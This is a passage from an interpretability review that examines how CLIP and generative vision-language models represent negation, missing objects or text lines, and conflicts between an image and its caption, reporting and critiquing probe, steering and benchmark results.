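Steering improved scores by 7 to 9 points, though this gain may be slightly overstated because the researchers seem to have chosen α on the same queries they used to measure it. Steering needed only 4,000 captions and their negations, while the trained model needed millions of examples. Which of the two is better depends on the judge. The researchers also tried ten unusual queries, such as "a giraffe but not outdoors". Steering put a suitable image first for eight of them, and plain CLIP did so for six.

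This is causal evidence that the direction affects how CLIP handles negated queries. It does not show that the direction encodes scope, because the same vector is added to every query and cannot specify whether the cashier or the cart should be missing. Any such information has to come from the query's own hidden states. Adding the vector might also make CLIP rank emptier scenes higher in general. Researchers could check this by adding it to affirmative queries, where images with fewer objects should not rise in the ranking if the effect is specific to negation, and by adding random vectors of the same size.

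### Training on negated captions

The most direct fix is to train the model on more negations. Alhamoud and colleagues generated tens of millions of captions, some of them in sets of four with one correct caption, like the benchmark's questions. Training on the full set raised CLIP's multiple-choice accuracy on COCO from 39.2% to 54.4%. Training on the same images with ordinary captions lowered it to 34.7%, so the gain on this task came from the negations. But the negation-trained model was also one of the five that Alshehri and colleagues tested on "no X", and its AUROC was 0.13, meaning it still usually ranked images with X above images without it.

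Training on negation can also teach a model the wrong thing. In Alhamoud and colleagues' plots, CoN-CLIP, a version of CLIP trained on negation, placed negated captions near a single point, whatever object they named. Sammani and colleagues found that CoN-CLIP returned pictures of toilets for "a kitchen with no fridge", and it scored 30.7% on SimpleNeg, well below plain CLIP.

Yet CoN-CLIP scores 99.7% on the validation set of its own training data, according to Xiao and colleagues. That dataset uses negated captions as wrong answers, so a model can do well by moving every negated caption away from every image. CoN-CLIP probably doesn't collapse all negated captions into one vector, because its AUROC for "no X" was 0.17, while a model that gave every "no X" the same vector would average about 0.5.

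### Subtracting the excluded concept

Other methods leave CLIP unchanged and treat "not" as a penalty. CLIPGlasses, the method of Xiao and colleagues, computes

score = similarity to the caption − λ × similarity to the excluded concept

One small network extracts a vector for the excluded concept from the caption, and a second sets λ between 0 and 1. In the dog example, the cat photograph scores higher than the dog photograph once λ exceeds about 0.73. The second network set λ higher for "no" than for "may not be".

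CLIPGlasses generalised better than CoN-CLIP. After training on the same data, it scored 34.5% on NegBench's COCO questions, compared with 25.7% for CoN-CLIP. This is still low for questions with four options. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that negating properties that aren't visible, as in "not authentic", remains a problem.

SpaceVLM needs no training of CLIP. A language model splits a caption such as "a dog but not a cat" into "a dog" and "a cat", and CLIP turns each into a vector. Around each vector, SpaceVLM defines a region of similar directions and looks for the middle of the area that is inside the dog region but outside the cat region. The new query vector is

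[sin(α + θ/2) · dog − sin(α − θ/2) · cat] / sin θ

where θ is the angle between the two vectors and α is the angular radius of the regions. If the vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.9 and the regions extend to a similarity of 0.92, the result is about 1.35 × dog − 0.40 × cat. For all its geometry, the method amounts to a subtraction whose weights depend on how similar the two concepts are.

### Rewriting the query in positive terms

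Pokhrel and colleagues avoid asking CLIP about negation at all. Their method, NAES, uses a small text model to find the negated part of a caption. For "a kitchen with no toaster", it matches "a kitchen" and then applies a small correction according to how strongly the image matches "a toaster". For "no toaster", nothing positive remains, so it measures the evidence e for a toaster and computes

score = 2c − e

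where c is a reference value, fitted on other images, at which a toaster is as likely to be present as absent. This reverses the ranking and also keeps the scores on the same scale as those of affirmative captions. With c = 0.24 in the dog example, "no dog" scores 0.18 on the dog photograph and 0.30 on the cat photograph. Alshehri and colleagues use a similar approach, which estimates the probability p that each object is present, replaces it with 1 − p for excluded objects and applies "and" or "or" outside the model.

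The next table compares repairs to the same version of CLIP on NegBench's multiple-choice questions. It includes PeakPatch, from Lu, Chen and Chaterji's 2026 paper *What CLIP Knows but Cannot Say*. Pokhrel and colleagues describe PeakPatch as a lightweight network that corrects CLIP's scores using information from CLIP's intermediate layers.

| Method | COCO, all questions | COCO, purely negative answers | VOC2007, all questions |
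|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 39.2% | 6.6% | 37.9% |
| Training on negated captions | 54.2% | 33.2% | 60.1% |
| SpaceVLM | 66.3% | 71.8% | 81.1% |
| PeakPatch | 74.3% | 63.2% | 65.5% |
| NAES, each option scored separately | 70.3% | 68.1% | 81.0% |
| NAES, options compared | 78.7% | 84.5% | 91.5% |

The figures come from different papers, and the methods used different information from the benchmarks. Kazemi Ranjbar and colleagues tuned SpaceVLM's regions for each dataset and trained its caption splitter on part of the benchmark. NAES got its best result by replacing the reference value with an average over the objects mentioned in the four options, information a search engine would not have. Its accuracy fell by 9 to 16 points with six or eight options instead of four.

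SpaceVLM and NAES do well because CLIP recognises objects well and a separate text model identifies what "not" applies to. Their success is therefore weak evidence about whether CLIP represents "no dog". PeakPatch is more relevant because it uses CLIP's own hidden states, although its added network, like a probe, could learn patterns that CLIP itself does not use.

A low score for a toaster does not establish that the picture has no toaster, since it may be small or partly hidden. Pokhrel and colleagues also distinguish missing objects from other things a caption can deny. For the caption "a fruit not in a bowl", finding a bowl in the picture does not show whether the fruit is in it.

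## Missing objects, missing parts and missing text

Unlike CLIP, a generative vision-language model processes an image and a question together, so its hidden states could represent that a toaster mentioned in the question is not in the image. The missing thing may also be something the prompt doesn't mention, such as a bicycle's handlebar or a line of a poem. To detect such a gap, a model must either predict what should be there or compare the input with a complete copy.

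### Neurons that respond to words with no visual counterpart

Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Response of Large Vision-Language Models to Visually Absent Tokens*, looked for an absence signal in LLaVA-1.5. They built pairs of photographs that differ in one element, such as a dog lying on a meadow and a dog lying on a bed. For each photograph, they asked one yes-or-no question that fit it and one that named the element from the other photograph. LLaVA-1.5 answered 95.2% of the first kind correctly but only 48.0% of the second. On open questions such as "What is the dog lying on?", it was right 88.6% of the time, so it could usually recognise the meadow even though it often agreed when a question mentioned a bed.

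The researchers then recorded every feed-forward neuron's activation on words for things in the picture and on words for things missing from it. They sorted the activations into bins and scored how little the two groups overlap:

score = 1 − Σₖ √(pₖ qₖ)

Here pₖ and qₖ are the shares of the "present" and "absent" activations that fall into bin k. Suppose there are two bins, and a neuron's activation falls into the upper one for 90% of absent things and 10% of present things. The neuron's score is 1 − (√0.09 + √0.09) = 0.4. Identical distributions score 0, and distributions with no overlap score 1.

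A neuron that is more active for present things would score just as high, so a high score alone does not show that a neuron encodes absence. But in the examples Kim and colleagues plot, the high-scoring neurons are more active for absent things. These neurons also respond more similarly to two different words for absent things than to the same word when the thing it names is present and when it is absent. They are therefore closer to a general signal that a word has no counterpart in the image than to a specific signal for "no bed". Because the signal appears at a word in the question, it is also closer to a signal of mismatch between text and image than to a record of what the image lacks.

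Kim and colleagues computed the scores only from questions the model had answered correctly, so the answer was always "no" when the thing was absent. A neuron that only helps produce the word "no" would therefore also score well. However, the selected neurons stayed active for absent things even when the model wrongly answered "yes", which is evidence against this explanation.

To test whether the model causally uses these neurons, the researchers selected the 100 highest-scoring ones in each of nine middle layers. These 900 neurons are about 0.26% of the total.

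| Change to the neurons | "Yes" questions correct | "No" questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 48.0% |
| 900 high-scoring neurons set to zero | 96.0% | 41.5% |
| 900 random neurons set to zero | 95.2% | 48.5% |
| 900 high-scoring neurons doubled | 95.2% | 50.5% |
| 900 random neurons doubled | 95.2% | 47.7% |

Zeroing the 900 neurons produces changes in the predicted direction, while zeroing random neurons has almost no effect. But the changes are small, since most correct "no" answers remained. The random neurons matched the 900 in number but may not have matched them in usual activity, so zeroing them may have been a milder change.

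### A detector built on these neurons

Kim and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell absent from present things using the activations of the high-scoring neurons. Their implementation has a hidden layer of 128 units, so it could combine the activations in ways a linear probe cannot, although they call it linear. If the classifier flags any word in a question as referring to something absent, they replace the model's answer with "no", and otherwise with "yes".

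The next table shows the effect on their own questions and on POPE, a standard test of whether a model can tell if a given object is in an image. Its adversarial version uses questions about absent objects that often appear alongside the pictured ones.

| Model and test | "Yes" questions | "No" questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, own questions | 95.2% → 89.5% | 48.0% → 77.5% | 71.6% → 83.5% |
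| LLaVA-1.5, adversarial POPE | 90.7% → 78.2% | 68.8% → 91.5% | 79.8% → 84.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B, adversarial POPE | 85.1% → 78.0% | 79.3% → 89.9% | 82.2% → 84.0% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B, adversarial POPE | 84.6% → 76.5% | 89.1% → 94.5% | 86.8% → 85.5% |

The detector catches more absent things but also wrongly rejects more present ones. This trade-off helps LLaVA-1.5, which answers "yes" far too often, and slightly hurts Qwen2-VL, which does not. Requiring a higher probability before LLaVA-1.5 answers "yes" might therefore achieve some of the same gain without the detector.

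The detector for LLaVA-1.5 was 97.6% accurate on held-out validation examples, compared with 83.5% in the table. The validation examples, like the training examples, came only from questions the model had answered correctly. The detector is evidently less reliable on questions where the model's answer needs correcting.

A further test separates absence from error by using questions that name something absent but whose correct answer is "yes", such as "Is this object used for hanging clothes?" for a picture of an empty hanger. The method answered 90% to 98% of these questions correctly, depending on the model. Either the signal depends on how the question uses the word for the absent thing, or the detector rarely fires on questions unlike those in its training.

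### Probes for the object itself

Another approach is to train a probe for the presence of an object and test whether it detects the object's removal. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) covered one object with a black patch in each of 500 photographs commonly used to train vision-language models. LLaVA-1.5 7B correctly answered that the object was absent in 49.0% of cases, and Qwen2-VL 72B in 64.2%. The much smaller Qwen2-VL 2B did so in 94.2%, so greater size did not help within the Qwen2-VL family.

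Li and colleagues trained linear probes on ordinary photographs to detect whether an object was present, then applied them to the patched ones. The probes were right in about 95% of cases or more at every stage of the model, compared with 80.8% for the model's own answers. Because the training photographs had no patches, the probes could not have learned to treat a patch as a sign of absence. But they detect presence, so a low reading for "dog" may mean only that the model's feature for dogs is inactive, not that the model represents the dog's absence.

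The researchers' evidence does not establish their conclusion that the fault lies in the output head, the final matrix that turns a hidden state into word scores. Their probes average the hidden states over many positions, but the output head receives only the state at the last token. Information about the missing object could be present at the image positions and never reach the last token, which would be a failure of attention. Li and colleagues reduced hallucinations by retraining only the output head, but a change there can compensate for an error that arose earlier.

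An example from another experiment suggests that some errors start with the image. *Causal Decoding for Hallucination-Resistant Multimodal Large Language Models* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows a skateboarding photograph with no bench, which LLaVA described as having two. A probe gave a high probability of a bench at certain image patches. Those positions come before all the text, so the model's own words cannot have influenced them. This is a single example, and the probe was trained on labels recording which objects LLaVA mentioned, not which were in the picture, so it may detect whatever in the image leads LLaVA to mention a bench.

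### Components that push towards "yes"

Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, used activation patching to find which parts of a model cause a false "yes", which probes cannot determine. They tested five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. They ran each model on an adversarial POPE question, then ran it again with enough noise in the image features to reduce accuracy to chance. They then restored one component at a time, either the attention or the feed-forward part of one layer, to its value from the first run. They measured each component's effect by how much restoring it raised the correct answer's logit relative to the wrong answer's.

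Between 26 and 48 components per model had clearly different effects in correct and hallucinated answers. Liu and colleagues call those with a higher effect in correct answers the grounding pathway, and the others the hallucination pathway. In hallucinated answers, restoring a grounding component usually made the wrong answer more likely. They infer that the grounding components have come to carry information about the false object in these cases, so weak visual evidence is not the full explanation.

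Much of this reversal may follow from the method. When a model hallucinates, the wrong answer by definition has a higher logit than the correct one in the original run. If the correct answer's logit minus the wrong answer's is −2 in the original run and 0 in the noisy run, restoring any component that matters will tend to move the difference from 0 towards −2. The grounding components were also selected because their effect was lower in hallucinated answers.

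The intervention by Liu and colleagues is better evidence. They scaled down the outputs of hallucination components, choosing the strength on 100 questions and testing it on 400 others. Hallucinations fell by between 40% and 76%, while accuracy dropped by at most 2 percentage points. Scaling down random components tended to increase hallucinations slightly. Switching off the grounding pathway reduced accuracy to chance.

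The absolute reductions can be small. In LLaVA, the 40% reduction was a drop from 5.0% to 3.0%, or at most eight questions. Fewer false "yes" answers should raise accuracy, unless the model also misses more objects that are there. Where accuracy stayed level or fell, the intervention must have made the model more likely to answer "no" in general.

The same components seem to contribute to some other errors. With the settings unchanged, suppressing them reduced errors about relations between objects by 36% to 47% in three of the five models. Errors about attributes fell noticeably in only two. These results don't require a representation of absence, because a correct "no" could result from weak support for "yes". Similarly, late attention heads in language models can promote "frog" despite a "not".

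### Photographs with an essential part removed

A picture of a kettle leads viewers to expect a spout, whereas a picture doesn't lead them to expect a bed just because a question mentions one. In *MissingBench-Verified*, Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested models on 452 photographs from which they had removed one part that the object needs to function, such as an aircraft's vertical stabiliser or a bicycle's handlebar. They used a generative image editor for 64% of the photographs and a manual eraser for the rest. They asked each model whether the part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible, in both the edited photograph and the original.

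Nine models released in 2026 took the test in October of that year. The last two columns show the results when Luo and colleagues added a simulated object detector report stating that the part was not detected.

| Model | Originals correct | Edited images correct | Edited, report before the question | Edited, report after a first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.1% | 70.1% | 74.8% | 76.3% |
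| Qwen3.8 Omni Flash | 96.5% | 60.4% | 63.5% | 76.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98.5% | 54.2% | 55.3% | 61.5% |
| Grok 4.7 | 94.2% | 50.0% | 60.6% | 63.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.8% | 46.9% | 52.4% | 62.6% |
| GLM 5.3 FlashX | 97.8% | 46.2% | 56.9% | 61.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 96.5% | 45.1% | 55.5% | 75.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 99.1% | 42.7% | 52.9% | 59.7% |
| MiMo v2.6 Pro | 96.2% | 39.6% | 47.1% | 57.7% |
| People | 100.0% | 97.6% | | |

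The models' results on the original images show that they know the parts and can see them from that angle. When they answered wrongly on edited images, they described the missing part as "clearly visible" more often than as "hard to see". All nine models failed on 73 of the images, and all nine succeeded on 72. The figure for people is an upper reference, because Luo and colleagues also used the three annotators' answers to decide which images to edit again.

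The models make these errors even when the prompt doesn't name the removed part. Luo and colleagues asked five of the models to list every part they could see, without naming any. MiMo v2.6 Pro still listed the removed part for about half of the edited images, and Gemini 3.8 Flash for about a fifth. After the researchers corrected for parts that models leave out anyway, the five ranked in the same order as before. The models seem to fill in parts that such an object usually has.

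A correct report helped every model, and it helped more when it came after the model's first answer than before the question. Even then, 44% to 85% of the initial errors remained. The timing may not explain the difference, because the later request also showed the model its own answer and told it to reconsider. The report appeared only with edited images, where it is true, so the test cannot show whether the models weighed the evidence or deferred to the report.

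Specialised detectors did no better. Luo and colleagues gave three of them the part's name as a query and used their confidence scores to separate original images from those with the part edited out. The AUROCs were 0.64, 0.59 and 0.49. At its usual threshold, one detector reported the missing part in 89% of the edited images.

### Signs of absence or signs of editing

Luo and colleagues examined Qwen3-VL-8B, whose hidden states are accessible, to find out whether the information is lost or just unused. The model recognised the missing part in only 29.4% of edited images when it reasoned before answering. At each layer, they trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the prompt's last token to distinguish edited images from originals. They kept all versions of a photograph in the same data split.

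| Readout | AUROC, edited against original images |
|---|---|
| Probe, layer 1 | 0.87 |
| Probe, layers 2 to 36 | 0.89 to 0.94 |
| Logit lens, layers 1 to 32 | 0.29 to 0.64 |
| Logit lens, layers 33 to 36 | 0.65 to 0.75 |
| Model's immediate answer, without reasoning | 0.82 |

The immediate answer contains more information than the 29.4% figure captures. On average, the model gave "not visible" a probability of 0.42 for edited images and 0.09 for originals. This separates the two groups fairly well, but the probability for edited images is often still too low to make "not visible" the model's top answer.

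The probe may be more accurate than the model's answers because it detects signs of editing, not because the model represents the missing part and fails to use that information. The probe was trained to separate edited images from originals, and a generative editor redraws the picture, often at a different resolution. People rated the edited images 2.8 on a five-point scale of visible editing, against 1.4 for the originals. The probe also works at the first layer, which is probably too early for the model to represent a missing part, such as a kettle's spout.

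As a control, Luo and colleagues trained some probes on the image positions where the part had been and others on a region far away from it. The AUROC was 0.727 for the removed part and 0.734 for the distant region. If the probe had detected the absence at its location, the first figure should have been higher. A vision encoder mixes information across patches, so the distant region could contain something about the missing part, but traces of editing explain both figures more simply. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their probe cannot distinguish a missing part from traces of editing.

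Their photographs could be used for a stricter test of whether a probe detects a missing part or only traces of editing. Many of the source photographs appear in several versions, each with a different part removed. Researchers could show a model a bicycle without its handlebar and ask about the handlebar, then about the front wheel. The traces of editing are the same for both questions, so a probe that responds only to the first would be detecting that the part asked about is missing. It would also help to have the editor redraw a part without removing it.

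The steering results do not settle the question either. Adding a vector at layer 18 made immediate "not visible" answers more common both for edited images (54.7%, up from 37.4%) and for originals (13.4%, up from 5.6%). The AUROC did not change, as expected when every image receives the same vector. A different vector at layer 27 raised correct reasoned answers on edited images from 27.9% to 65.2%, but it also raised wrong ones on originals from 2.8% to 21.8%. Balanced accuracy rose from 62.6% to 71.7%, but a model that answers "visible" too often can gain this much from a general shift towards "not visible". Adding the probe's own direction at layer 27 did not improve the reasoned answers, although the probe there had an AUROC of 0.92.

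Telling the model it was "a careful visual inspector" and asking it to think step by step raised its score on edited images from 29.4% to 45.6%.

### Answers without an image

Vision-language models often answer questions about an image confidently even when they haven't been given one, which researchers call a mirage. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) asked in *Mirage Probes* whether a model that has been given an image might still answer in the same way, without relying on the image.

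No one can observe this directly, so they used a rule of thumb. They ran each question with and without its image, then labelled the response given with the image. They called it mirage-like if the response without the image gave the same answer in similar words, and not mirage-like if the model, when run without the image, pointed out that it could not see one. They then rephrased questions until the same image produced one response of each kind, which kept the topic constant.

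Linear probes on the hidden states of two models separated the two kinds moderately well. On radiology questions, the probes were 75% accurate for Ovis2.5-2B and 72% for Qwen3-VL-32B, where guessing gives 50%. A classifier that used only the response text reached 62% and 59%. On a mixture of three benchmarks, the Qwen probe reached only 61%, against 52% for the text classifier. When Ben-Levi and colleagues used all the labelled responses instead of matched pairs, the text classifier was more accurate than the Qwen probe.

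Another probe reached up to 98% using the difference between a model's activations with and without the image. This result is less impressive than it appears because the label depends on how similar the two responses are, and the probe's input included activations averaged over the words of those responses. A probe could therefore do well by detecting that one response is an answer and the other a refusal.

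Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that mirages may arise in two ways, either because a model answers from the text alone or because it builds up false visual content and answers as if it had seen it. They measured how much a question's text raises the log-probability of the correct answer compared with a blank prompt such as "What is the answer?". In Ovis2.5-2B, the text raised it by an average of 1.20 and 0.30 on two benchmarks of expert questions but lowered it by 0.41 on the radiology questions. Mirages on the radiology questions therefore seem to need something beyond clues in the text, possibly imagined visual content. This evidence is indirect, and the researchers present the distinction as a hypothesis that still needs causal tests.

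### Lines missing from a text

Text allows a cleaner test, because deleting a line leaves no visible mark. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave language models a complete document and a copy with about 10% of its elements deleted, and asked which were missing. The 4,302 documents are poems, sequences of numbers and lists of code changes. The F1 score combines precision, the share of the listed lines that are really missing, with recall, the share of the missing lines that the model lists.

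| Model | Poems | Numbers | Code changes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.3 | 37.7 | 28.7 | 30.6 |

A short program that compares the two copies would find every missing line. The same kinds of model are very good at finding added text. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines instead of deleting them, three models scored about 99.5 on poems and at least 86.2 on code changes. This comparison exaggerates the gap between finding added text and finding missing text, because the inserted lines came from *Harry Potter*, and a model can spot those in a poem without consulting the original.

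Fu and colleagues suspect that the attention mechanism is responsible. An attention head compares a query q from one position with a key k from every position it can attend to, and gives position j the weight

weight(j) = exp(q · kⱼ) / Σₘ exp(q · kₘ)

A line deleted from the second copy of a text has no position there, so it has no key for an attention head to match. In an invented example, a head matches a line in the original to the same line in the second copy. That line scores 5 and each of the 99 other lines scores 1, so after softmax it gets about 36% of the attention weight. If the line is deleted, the weights still have to add up to 1, so each of the other lines gets about 1%. The head then returns an average of unrelated lines. Later layers would have to infer the gap from the lack of a clear match, which is possible but harder than responding to something present.

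Fu and colleagues tested the idea by putting a marker reading "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. The average score rose from 66.9 to 83.3 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (without reasoning), from 35.5 to 52.1 for GPT-4.1 mini and from 40.2 to 62.1 for Llama 4 Maverick. A row of underscores also helped, though less. The improvement fits the hypothesis, but besides giving attention a target, the marker shows how many gaps there are and where, so the model only has to look up what stood between two known lines. The researchers did not examine any attention heads and describe the result as initial evidence.

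They also found, to their surprise, that models did worse when fewer lines were missing. The scoring could explain part of this. A model that lists every line as missing has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to p, the share of lines that are missing, so its F1 is 2p/(1 + p). That is 18% when a tenth of the lines are missing and 67% when half are. The researchers propose another explanation, that adjacent deletions are easier because the model can keep copying until it reaches a line that is still there.

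Reasoning raised scores by only 7.9% and used about 8,000 extra tokens per document. Reasoning models often wrote several times as much text as the document contained. They may have been reconstructing it line by line, which would let them find omissions by checking whether each line was present.

The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, and Gemini 2.5 Flash still leads the ranking on the benchmark's project page, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, with a score of 71.2. We can therefore infer little from these scores about the strongest current models, especially those that can write and run a comparison program.

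Two related studies from August 2026 suggest that omissions remain harder to detect than additions when no such program would help. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* planted errors in lists of acceptable answers and had models review them. Models with 7 to 14 billion parameters caught wrong additions six to seven times as often as omissions. GPT-5.1's ratio was only about 1.5, but on lists whose complete contents were known, it reported a missing item about as often when nothing was missing as when something was.

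*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models that check clinical notes. A panel reviewed the errors that models had proposed and upheld 32.2% of the alleged wrong doses, compared with 6.1% of the alleged omissions. An automated search for better instructions found a remedy, which was to have the model list what the note should contain and check for each item. Markers like those in AbsenceBench can't help here, because placing them requires already knowing what is missing.

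## Disagreement between an image and its caption

A mismatch between an image and its caption is a relation between two inputs, unlike a missing handlebar, which is a fact about one photograph. The caption "a dog" is wrong for a photograph of a cat but right for a photograph of a dog, so a model can't detect the mismatch from the caption or the photograph alone. A model could have one feature for what the image shows and another for what the caption describes without internally representing that the two disagree.

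### Why a sum of two parts cannot show a mismatch

If a hidden state holds two yes-or-no facts separately, a linear probe for mismatch gets at most three of the four combinations right. The same limit applies to any hidden state that is the sum of an image part f(a) and a caption part g(b), where a is the animal in the photograph and b is the animal in the caption, however complicated f and g are. A linear probe with weights w gives this state the score

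w · (f(a) + g(b)) = w · f(a) + w · g(b)

The image and the caption each contribute an amount that doesn't depend on the other. In an invented example, an image of a cat contributes 2 and an image of a dog contributes 5, while the caption "cat" contributes 1 and the caption "dog" contributes 3.

| | Caption "a cat" | Caption "a dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Cat photograph | 3 | 5 |
| Dog photograph | 6 | 8 |

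The scores for the two matching pairs add up to 3 + 8 = 11, and the scores for the two mismatching pairs add up to 5 + 6 = 11. The totals are equal for any choice of numbers because each includes all four contributions once. If a threshold separated the two groups, both scores in one group would be higher than both in the other, and the totals would differ. So no threshold separates the groups, and the AUROC is always 0.5.

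More labels don't help, because any two of them form a square like this one. If all combinations are equally common, the probe's balanced accuracy can't exceed 75%.

A linear probe that does much better than this on balanced pairs shows that the model has combined the two sources, but not that it represents disagreement in general. The hidden state might contain a separate feature for each combination, such as "cat photograph with dog caption", and the probe could learn which combinations are mismatches. Even a network with random weights mixes its inputs to some extent, which is why probes could read some binding from random encoders. A stricter test uses labels the probe has never seen.

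In a generative vision-language model, attention heads can combine information from the image and the text. Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026) found one form of this in Qwen2.5-VL 7B and InternVL3 8B (*Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*). They placed a question before an image of coloured shapes, so that the image positions could attend to the words. In the middle and late layers, a linear probe could predict from an object's hidden states whether the question referred to that object. The probe performed at chance when the text listed the objects but contained no question.

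This mark also affects the model's answers. When the question was how many green shapes there were, adding the corresponding vector to the representation of a blue cross could change the answer from 1 to 2. Adding the vector changed the answer as intended in about 60% of counting questions and in nearly all questions of two other kinds, while random vectors of the same size did so less often. The mark depends on both the words and the picture, so a plain sum of the two could not produce it. But the mark indicates that an object fits a phrase, and its absence alone does not signal a conflict.

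### Four models and a wrong caption

*How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (Hua, Yun and Pavlick, 2025) reports the most direct search for a mismatch signal. The study paired images from five labelled datasets with captions that each contained a randomly chosen wrong label, such as "A photo of a cat" for a picture of a dog. The prompt then asked either what was in the image or what the caption said, and offered five options that included both labels. Each question therefore had one correct answer, even though the image and caption disagreed.

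One study gave four models of about 7 billion parameters (LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision) images with conflicting captions and asked about either the image or the caption. Nearly all of them did worse than when they received only the one they were asked about, and most of their wrong answers gave the label from the other. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision lost much more accuracy on questions about the caption than on questions about the image. Qwen2.5-VL's bias depended on the dataset. It named the pictured object correctly 91.7% of the time on Pascal VOC, which contains ordinary photographs, but only 34.5% of the time on CIFAR-10, which contains very small ones. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) reports similar shifts with the dataset and the order of the inputs, and concludes that a preference for image or text is not a fixed property of a model.

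Hua and colleagues considered three explanations for the errors. The model might lose information from one source, fail to detect that the sources conflict, or give one source too much weight.

They tested the first by training linear probes to read the image's label and the caption's label from the hidden states. After the early layers, both probes were highly accurate whichever source the question was about, so the models had kept both labels.

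For the second, they trained a linear probe to distinguish matching from mismatching pairs. Its accuracy rose from layer to layer and approached 1.0 in the last layers, well above the 75% it could reach if the model only added the two sources together. It also peaked later than the two single-source probes, which is expected if the model first represents each source and then compares them.

### Labels the probe had not seen

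Hua and colleagues also checked whether the probe had merely learned particular combinations. They divided the labels into three groups, trained the probe on pairs from two groups and tested it on three kinds of pairs:

- With both labels from the training groups, accuracy rose with depth to nearly 1.0 on every dataset except the one about bird colours.
- With both labels from the unseen group, accuracy was about the same in the middle layers and slightly lower in the last ones.
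- With one label from each, accuracy was very low in the early layers, starting at 0%.

The second result is the study's best evidence for a general mismatch signal, because a probe that had memorised combinations would fail on new labels. The drop in the last layers suggests the signal there depends more on the particular labels.

The mixed pairs are harder to interpret. They are all mismatches, because a label from one group can never match a label from another, so an accuracy of 0% means the probe called every pair a match. Hua and colleagues suspect the probe was biased because this set differs so much from its training data. Whatever the cause, the probe had no general rule for mismatch at that depth, so the middle layers are a better place to look for one.

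They also caution that a decodable signal does not imply that the model uses it appropriately. The models' answers support this caution, since models in which a mismatch could be detected with near-perfect accuracy often reported the wrong source.

### Which source the model reports

Hua and colleagues' third explanation, that one source gets too much weight, fits the errors best. They sorted the hidden states of mismatched pairs into as many clusters as there were labels, without using the labels themselves. They then measured whether the clusters matched the image labels or the caption labels. On CIFAR-100, Qwen2.5-VL's clusters matched the caption labels even when the question was about the image. On Pascal VOC, they matched the labels of whichever source the question was about.

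Across all models, datasets and questions, the difference between the two measures in the last layer had a correlation of 0.94 with accuracy. But a model produces its answer directly from the last layer's hidden state, so if it is going to say "cat" because of the caption, that state will naturally resemble those of other cases where it says "cat". The correlation therefore shows that the layout of the states is associated with the answer, but not that it causes the answer.

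Interventions on attention heads provide causal evidence. Hua and colleagues multiplied the output of one head at a time in Qwen2.5-VL by factors from −10 to 10, at the last token of the prompt. They found router heads, which support whichever source the question asks about, and promotion heads, which support the same source regardless of the question. The table shows the model's accuracy when they multiplied the output of one head of each kind by 10.

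| Question and dataset | Unchanged | Router head | Image promotion head | Caption promotion head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image, Pascal VOC | 91.7% | 95.2% | 96.3% | 73.5% |
| Image, CIFAR-10 | 34.5% | 44.5% | 47.5% | 24.8% |
| Image, bird colours | 59.4% | 60.8% | 63.1% | 40.3% |
| Caption, Pascal VOC | 86.0% | 92.3% | 55.0% | 96.3% |
| Caption, CIFAR-10 | 98.3% | 98.1% | 90.5% | 99.3% |
| Caption, bird colours | 78.1% | 73.2% | 43.5% | 95.6% |

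The heads were selected on Pascal VOC, so the other datasets are a fairer test. The promotion heads have the effects they are named for on every dataset, while the router head helps less consistently. No single head corrects the model's answers about CIFAR-10 images, most of which remain wrong.

Neither type of head needs a mismatch signal. A router head only has to respond to the word "image" or "caption" in the question and pass on the label from that source. It could do the same when the two sources agree, but this would go unnoticed because both labels are the same.

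In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) describe this evidence as correlational, although multiplying a head's output is an intervention. In their own study, they removed heads from five models of 3 to 10 billion parameters. They used pictures of recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, so the conflict was between the image and the model's stored knowledge. Removing 2.5% to 4.8% of the heads changed 68% to 96% of correct answers about an object's usual colour to the colour in the picture, but changed at most 7.5% of answers about the pictured colour. A small set of heads therefore determines whether the model answers from stored knowledge, but this too is evidence about how a model chooses a source, not about whether it detects a conflict.

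### Disagreement or indecision

A probe for mismatch could succeed by detecting something that usually accompanies it. Nguyen, Michaels and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Understanding Modality Conflict in Vision-Language Models*, ruled out several such cues in LLaVA-OneVision 7B. They used simple pictures, such as a blue circle, with captions that named the wrong colour. The probe's training and test sets shared no colours. Some captions without a conflict named the correct colour, so the probe could not rely on the presence of a colour word. Other captions without a conflict gave a colour to a different shape, so it could not rely on the number of colours. From layer 10 onwards, linear probes still distinguished conflicts from non-conflicts with high accuracy.

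The probe's estimate was highest when the model favoured neither colour, and lower and more variable when it strongly favoured one. Nguyen and colleagues take this as a sign that detecting a conflict and resolving it are separate processes. In support, they found that attention patterns began to differ between conflicting and non-conflicting inputs at earlier layers than between image-based and text-based answers.

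The probe might instead detect indecision. A wrong caption makes two colours plausible, and a probe that detects indecision would also give its highest estimates when the model is undecided between them. Researchers could test this with an unclear picture and no caption, which would leave the model undecided without any conflict between image and caption. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their probe does not show whether the signal influences the answer.

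### Does a conflict signal change the answer?

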